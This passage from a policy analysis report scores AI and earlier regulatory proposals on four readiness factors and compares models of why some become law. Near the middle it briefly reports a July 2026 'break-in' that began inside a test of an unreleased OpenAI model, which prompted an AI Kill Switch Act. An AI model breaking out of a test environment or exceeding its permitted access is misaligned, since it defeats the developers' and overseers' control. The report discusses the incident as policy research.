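| Political receptivity | Senate leaders negotiating, the Speaker unwilling to hurry, and the president opposed to new rules | Favourable majorities due in January; the president still opposed, and Democrats 31 House votes and 11 Senate votes short of an override |

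## Which model fits the cases

The scoring guide lets us compare eight cases: the 1962 drug law, the ozone treaty, the United States in 2023, Britain, the European Union, California's two bills, and Congress in autumn 2026. The scores are this report's illustration, not measurements from a published dataset, and a careful reader could score many of the cases one step higher or lower.

The American and British cases need two rows each. In autumn 2023, Congress did not pass the licensing law that senators had outlined, but the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order took effect. British ministers had two good chances to introduce a bill, in July 2024 and December 2026.

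### The scores and the reasons for them

| Proposal | Scientific verification | Public concern | Available solution | Political receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug amendments, October 1962 | Harm and cause confirmed | National scandal | Complete, accepted bill | Sponsors active in both chambers |
| Ozone treaty, September 1987 | Joint assessment of the risk; cause of the hole disputed | Real in the United States, slight elsewhere | Complete, adjustable text; no proven substitutes | Reagan in favour, Europeans reluctant |
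| US reporting duty, October 2023 | Mostly warnings and forecasts | Majority worried, low priority | Ready under an existing statute | Only the president had to agree |
| US licensing law, autumn 2023 | Mostly warnings and forecasts | Majority worried, low priority | Outline only | Congress undecided |
| EU model rules, December 2023 | Mostly warnings and forecasts | Some worry, very low priority | Legal text with gaps left to a code | Parliament in favour, three governments reluctant |
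| British bill, July 2024 | Early tests, little confirmed danger | Minor election issue | A promise without a text | Manifesto pledge and a large majority |
| SB 1047, September 2024 | Early tests, researchers divided | Just under half of Californians worried | Complete text, widely disputed duties | Legislature in favour, governor open to other rules |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Expert review and more tests, severe risks disputed | No clear change | Light text based on the governor's own report | Large majorities, governor wanted a law |
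| Congress, September 2026 | Break-ins confirmed, catastrophic risk uncertain | Majority worried, low priority | House bills, no agreed Senate text | President opposed |
| British bill, December 2026 | Official tests of cyber abilities, loss of control uncertain | Widespread worry, rank unclear | A list of gaps, no text | Ministers preferred voluntary testing |

Newsom's veto lowers SB 1047's score for the solution but not the score for his receptivity, because he said he wanted binding rules of another kind. Congress gets 0.25 for receptivity instead of 0 because members could in theory override a veto or attach a rule to a bill the president needed, though the prospects were poor in practice.

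The next table ranks the proposals by their mean score.

| Proposal | Verification | Concern | Solution | Receptivity | Mean | Product | Minimum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug amendments, 1962 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.563 | 0.75 | Became law |
| US reporting duty, 2023 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.25 | Took effect |
| SB 53, 2025 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.094 | 0.25 | Became law |
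| Ozone treaty, 1987 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.094 | 0.5 | Signed |
| Congress, 2026 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.047 | 0.25 | No law |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.023 | 0.25 | Vetoed |
| British bill, 2026 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.023 | 0.25 | No bill |
| EU model rules, 2023 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.016 | 0.25 | Became law |
| US licensing law, 2023 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.016 | 0.25 | No law |
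| British bill, 2024 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.012 | 0.25 | No bill |

### Sorting successes from failures

A fair comparison gives each formula the cut-off that misclassifies the fewest proposals. The mean classifies nine of the ten correctly with a cut-off between 0.50 and 0.56, and the product classifies the same nine correctly with a cut-off between 0.047 and 0.094. Both formulas misclassify the European Union's rules, which became law with scores no better than those of the American licensing plan.

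The weakest-factor model does worse. Every failed proposal has a lowest score of 0.25, but so do three that succeeded: the American reporting duty, the European rules and SB 53. In each of these three, the lowest score is for verification, concern or both.

No choice of weights can sort all ten cases correctly. SB 1047 scores at least as high as the European rules on every factor, so any model in which a higher score never lowers a case's ranking must rank it at least as high. Yet Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the European rules became law. Something outside the four scores must account for at least one of these results. The most likely explanation is that the European rules passed because they were part of the wider AI Act.

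A modified weakest-factor model does better than the original. It takes the minimum of only two factors, the available solution and political receptivity. All five successes then score at least 0.5, and four of the five failures score 0.25. The exception is SB 1047, which also scores 0.5 and lacked only a signature to become law. This version also sorts nine of the ten cases correctly, but this result counts for less because the version was chosen after the outcomes were known. Four factors can be combined into 15 sets, and at least one was likely to fit well.

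*Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) gives this model some independent support. Cairney compares a policy window to a space launch, which controllers abort unless every relevant factor is right. His factors follow Kingdon's three streams, so they don't include scientific verification. The ten proposals fit his account of solutions and motives reasonably well, but they don't test his requirement of heightened attention, because the scores measure public concern and he is writing about the attention of policymakers.

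### Moving the disputed scores

The table below shows how many proposals each model misplaces when one disputed score changes by one step. Scores based on the same evidence change together.

| Change | Additive | Multiplicative | Weakest-factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Concern about ozone falls to 0.25, since few people outside the United States worried | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Verification in all three 2023 rows falls to 0, since forecasts may count as speculation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
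| Concern in California rises to 0.5 for both bills | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification for SB 53 falls to 0.25, since developers produced much of the evidence | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Solution in Congress rises to 0.75, since the House had a complete bill | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Nine other changes do not affect these counts. They include giving Congress a 0 for receptivity, raising verification to 0.5 for both 2024 proposals, and treating the European text as more complete.

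In every version, the weakest-factor model applied to all four factors misplaces the most proposals, and the European rules rank below at least one proposal that failed. No successful proposal has a solution score below 0.5 in any version. The same is true of receptivity, unless the European rules' score is cut to 0.25 because three governments were reluctant. That would be harsh, since the three were one government short of a veto.

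The cases do not show whether adding or multiplying the readiness factors fits better. The two formulas tie at the start, and each does better than the other after some changes. One of those changes is still a problem for multiplication. If verification in 2023 was really zero, the plain product is also zero, which implies that the reporting duty and the European rules were impossible, yet both took effect.

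### Leaving out political receptivity

Receptivity is the easiest factor to infer from the outcome, so the models should also be tested without it. Without receptivity, the additive and multiplicative models each misplace two proposals, and the weakest-factor model misplaces four.

The additional error is the case of Congress in 2026. Without receptivity, it scores 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, and the 1987 ozone treaty scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. All three formulas therefore give both cases the same result, although governments signed the treaty and Congress passed nothing. Verification was stronger in 2026 and the ozone text was closer to finished, but the most visible difference is that Reagan backed strong controls and Trump opposed new rules.

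Without receptivity, the European rules and SB 1047 are identical on every remaining factor, so no formula using those factors can distinguish them. This suggests that receptivity contains information the other factors lack.

However, dropping it does not remove the problem of hindsight. The available-solution factor alone, with a cut-off between 0.5 and 0.75, sorts nine of the ten cases correctly, as many as the mean of all four factors does. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the guide gives a text a full score only if enough of those who must pass it accept its terms, which is already close to passage. A stricter test would score only whether a text was technically complete. SB 1047 would then score about as well as SB 53, and the factor would explain less.

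### Whether strong factors made up for weak ones

Two proposals succeeded despite thin evidence or low concern, and their strengths in other factors appear to have compensated. The reporting duty had a ready legal basis and needed only the president's agreement. SB 53's text was hard for the governor to reject.

The European rules passed with weak verification and weak concern, but strong factors did not make up for the weak ones, because none of the rules' four scores is above 0.5. The rules passed because of Parliament's insistence and the value of the wider bill, neither of which the four factors measure directly.

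Strong verification did not make up for weakness in the other factors. Congress and Britain both scored 0.75 on verification in 2026, and neither passed a law. Even a perfect verification score would have raised Britain's mean only to 0.50, below that of every successful case except the European one. This is consistent with the importance of insider access in the Oxfam campaigns that Shephard and colleagues compared.

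### A stricter rule needs more readiness

The clearest comparisons are between proposals made in the same place at nearly the same time. In the United States in autumn 2023, the proposed licensing law had a mean of 0.38 and the proposed reporting duty had 0.69, although Americans heard the same warnings and felt the same concern in both cases. In California, moving from SB 1047 to SB 53 raised the solution score from 0.5 to 1, while concern and receptivity stayed the same.

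A lighter rule seems to give fewer people a reason to object, which raises the scores for the solution and sometimes for receptivity. It may also need less proof. Among the five successes, verification was 0.25 for the American reporting duty and the European rules, which mostly require tests, documents and reports. It was 0.5 for the ozone treaty, which ordered deep cuts in production, and 1 for the drug law, which kept new drugs off the market until officials approved them. The European rules are a partial exception, since they also let the Commission withdraw a model. Five cases from three fields can't establish that the required proof rises with the burden, but one would expect this pattern if legislators consider the harm a mistaken rule could do.

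Narrowing a rule helps only if the objection is to its content. The House discussion draft of June 2026 required an audit every six months and would have let its transparency and audit duties expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act of July cut the audits to one a year. That concession could do little to win over a president who thought existing powers were enough. Illinois, however, passed a law with mandatory audits without narrowing it to match California's.

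A narrower rule may also fail to cover the event that drew attention to it. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, when the Hugging Face break-in was in the news. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in started inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The efficacy rule of 1962 was similarly only loosely connected to thalidomide.

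Light rules can be easier to undo as well, as the short life of the reporting duty showed.

### Did concern make politicians more receptive?

The drug law is the only case in which concern clearly came first and receptivity followed, within weeks of the July 1962 press reports.

Across the ten rows, receptivity does not rise with public concern. Average receptivity is 0.5 for the five proposals with a concern score of 0.5, and 0.69 for the four with a concern score of 0.25. This counts against the idea that public concern reliably makes governments more receptive, but the difference is too small and the sample too mixed to suggest that concern makes them less receptive.

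Changes over time in the United States support the same conclusion. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI from 2023 to 2025, yet the White House became more hostile to rules. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers in both parties, as well as governors, criticized Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. After the break-ins of July 2026, several senators became more willing to legislate, although no poll clearly showed that the public had become more worried. The senators seem to have reacted directly to the events and to insiders' warnings.

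Elections can also turn concern into receptivity, but more slowly. Anger about data centres probably helped Democrats win some seats, and the new majorities are friendlier to safety rules. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable wants to halt frontier development, told AP that support for unrestricted development would break "dramatically" once it started to weaken. This is a campaigner's prediction, but if it comes true, concern will have raised receptivity because voters replaced or frightened officeholders.

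### Organised interests, calendars and chance

A sceptic could say that rules result from bargains among organised interests, and that the four factors describe those bargains only superficially. On this view, a rule passes when the companies it binds accept it or are too weak to stop it. Much of the evidence fits. DuPont had commercial reasons to accept limits on CFCs, the European threshold spared European companies, and Anthropic supported SB 53 after legislators had weakened it.

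Bargaining explains what a rule contains better than when it passes. Drug companies had much the same interests in January 1962 as in October, but Kefauver's bill stalled in the first half of the year and passed in the second. In September 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo said that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If agreement among the main interests were enough, those measures should have moved quickly through Congress.

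Representative Obernolte blamed a slow process. Saxena reports that the June discussion draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, so its sponsors split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte still hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act after the midterms, in November, and a combined bill by December.

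The electoral calendar mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation. President Kennedy signed the drug amendments less than four weeks before the 1962 midterm elections. British ministers had a large majority and years to act, but produced no frontier bill. The 2024 European elections helped, because negotiators who had a text wanted to finish it before the vote. A deadline therefore seems to help a proposal that is nearly complete and stop one that is not, which is another reason to prepare early.

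Chance is harder to rule out, and the multiple streams framework has always allowed for it. Five successes can be distributed among ten ranked proposals in 252 ways, and in 10 of them some cut-off classifies at least nine proposals correctly. A ranking unrelated to the outcomes would therefore do as well as the mean about 4 per cent of the time. That would be mild evidence against chance if the scores had been set before the outcomes were known, but they were set afterwards.

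One governor's decision could also have changed how the models rank, so the ranking deserves little trust. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the modified weakest-factor model, which uses only solution and receptivity, would have sorted all ten cases correctly, and the additive and multiplicative models would each have misplaced two.

The scores omit a more systematic influence, the presence of a capable advocate. Möck, Vogeler and colleagues (2023), in *Relational coupling of multiple streams*, studied a German law to protect meat-processing workers, which reached the government's agenda in July 2020 after COVID-19 outbreaks in abattoirs. They argue that the outbreaks may have opened policy windows but do not fully explain why the law reached the agenda, and they look to the coupling of the streams to explain the rest. Kefauver, Wiener and the European Parliament each kept pushing a particular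 text, whereas in Britain many people called for a law but nobody in government had a bill.

### What ten rows can't settle

Ten cases are very few, and they are not independent. Both British cases concern the same governing party, the California bills share an author and a governor, and the three 2023 proposals rest on the same evidence about AI. Leaving out either California bill would remove much of the evidence that the text matters.

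The cases were also chosen partly because their outcomes were well known. New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws that the table omits, and Utah's bill died after the White House objected. A different selection could easily favour a different model. Shephard and colleagues instead used evaluations that Oxfam had picked at random, so unsuccessful campaigns had a fair chance of inclusion.

The factors also influence one another, so adding or multiplying the scores may count a single cause twice.

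DeLeo and Chow suggest a better design, which supplements the statistics with detailed tracing of windows, coupling and policy entrepreneurs. A similar study of AI bills in one state legislature would give researchers many observations instead of a single outcome, and they could settle on their measures before the next vote.

### Where limited effort would go furthest

If a campaign can raise only one factor by one step, the best choice depends on the model. Congress's scores in early December 2026 are roughly the same as in September, so the table below compares Congress with Britain in December.

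| Factor raised by one step | Mean, in either country | Product, Congress | Product, Britain | Minimum, Congress | Minimum, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific verification | Up 0.06 | Up by a third | Up by a third | No change | No change |
| Public concern | Up 0.06 | Up by half | Up by half | No change | No change |
| Available solution | Up 0.06 | Up by half | Doubles | No change | No change |
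| Political receptivity | Up 0.06 | Doubles | Doubles | Rises to 0.5 | No change |

Under the additive model, a campaign should do whatever costs least, which for many safety organisations means commissioning more tests. Under the other two models, this is a poor choice in both countries because verification is already the strongest factor. Some spending may still be necessary to keep verification strong. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told AP that AI models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful.

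For Congress, the multiplicative and weakest-factor models both imply that raising receptivity would help most. It is also the hardest factor to raise while the president opposes new rules. Owen Daniels, who suggested aligning Democratic bills with the White House's framework, warned that Democrats may then struggle to convince voters that a bill meets all their concerns.

An easier step is to settle on one text. Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure while Trahan revises the FRONTIER Act, and both want a federal minimum that states can exceed. Combining the two bills would leave the weakest readiness factor unchanged but raise the mean and product of the factors, and the finished text would be ready to add to a suitable bill if one came along. Under the weakest-factor model, Britain needs both a draft and a more willing government. Of the two, the draft is the one people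 outside government can work on, and the Commons committee has already listed what it should contain.

The California case is a rough test of the models as practical guides. If Wiener had followed the weakest-factor model after the 2024 veto, he would have worked on verification and public concern, where SB 1047 scored lowest. He mainly changed the text instead, and the next bill passed with public concern as low as before. Following the modified version, which is limited to solution and receptivity, would have led him to the right choice.

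Cairney's practical suggestions also favour preparation over gathering more evidence. He tells advocates to borrow solutions that have worked elsewhere and to plan around elections, which one study of Canadian politics found to be the most frequent source of policy windows. He also finds that individual advocates have more influence in smaller political systems, which supports spending on state legislatures while Washington is blocked. But he warns against expecting too much from a change of venue. After Scotland's smoking ban, he expected many other issues to move from London to Edinburgh in the same way, but he saw no other example in the next ten years.
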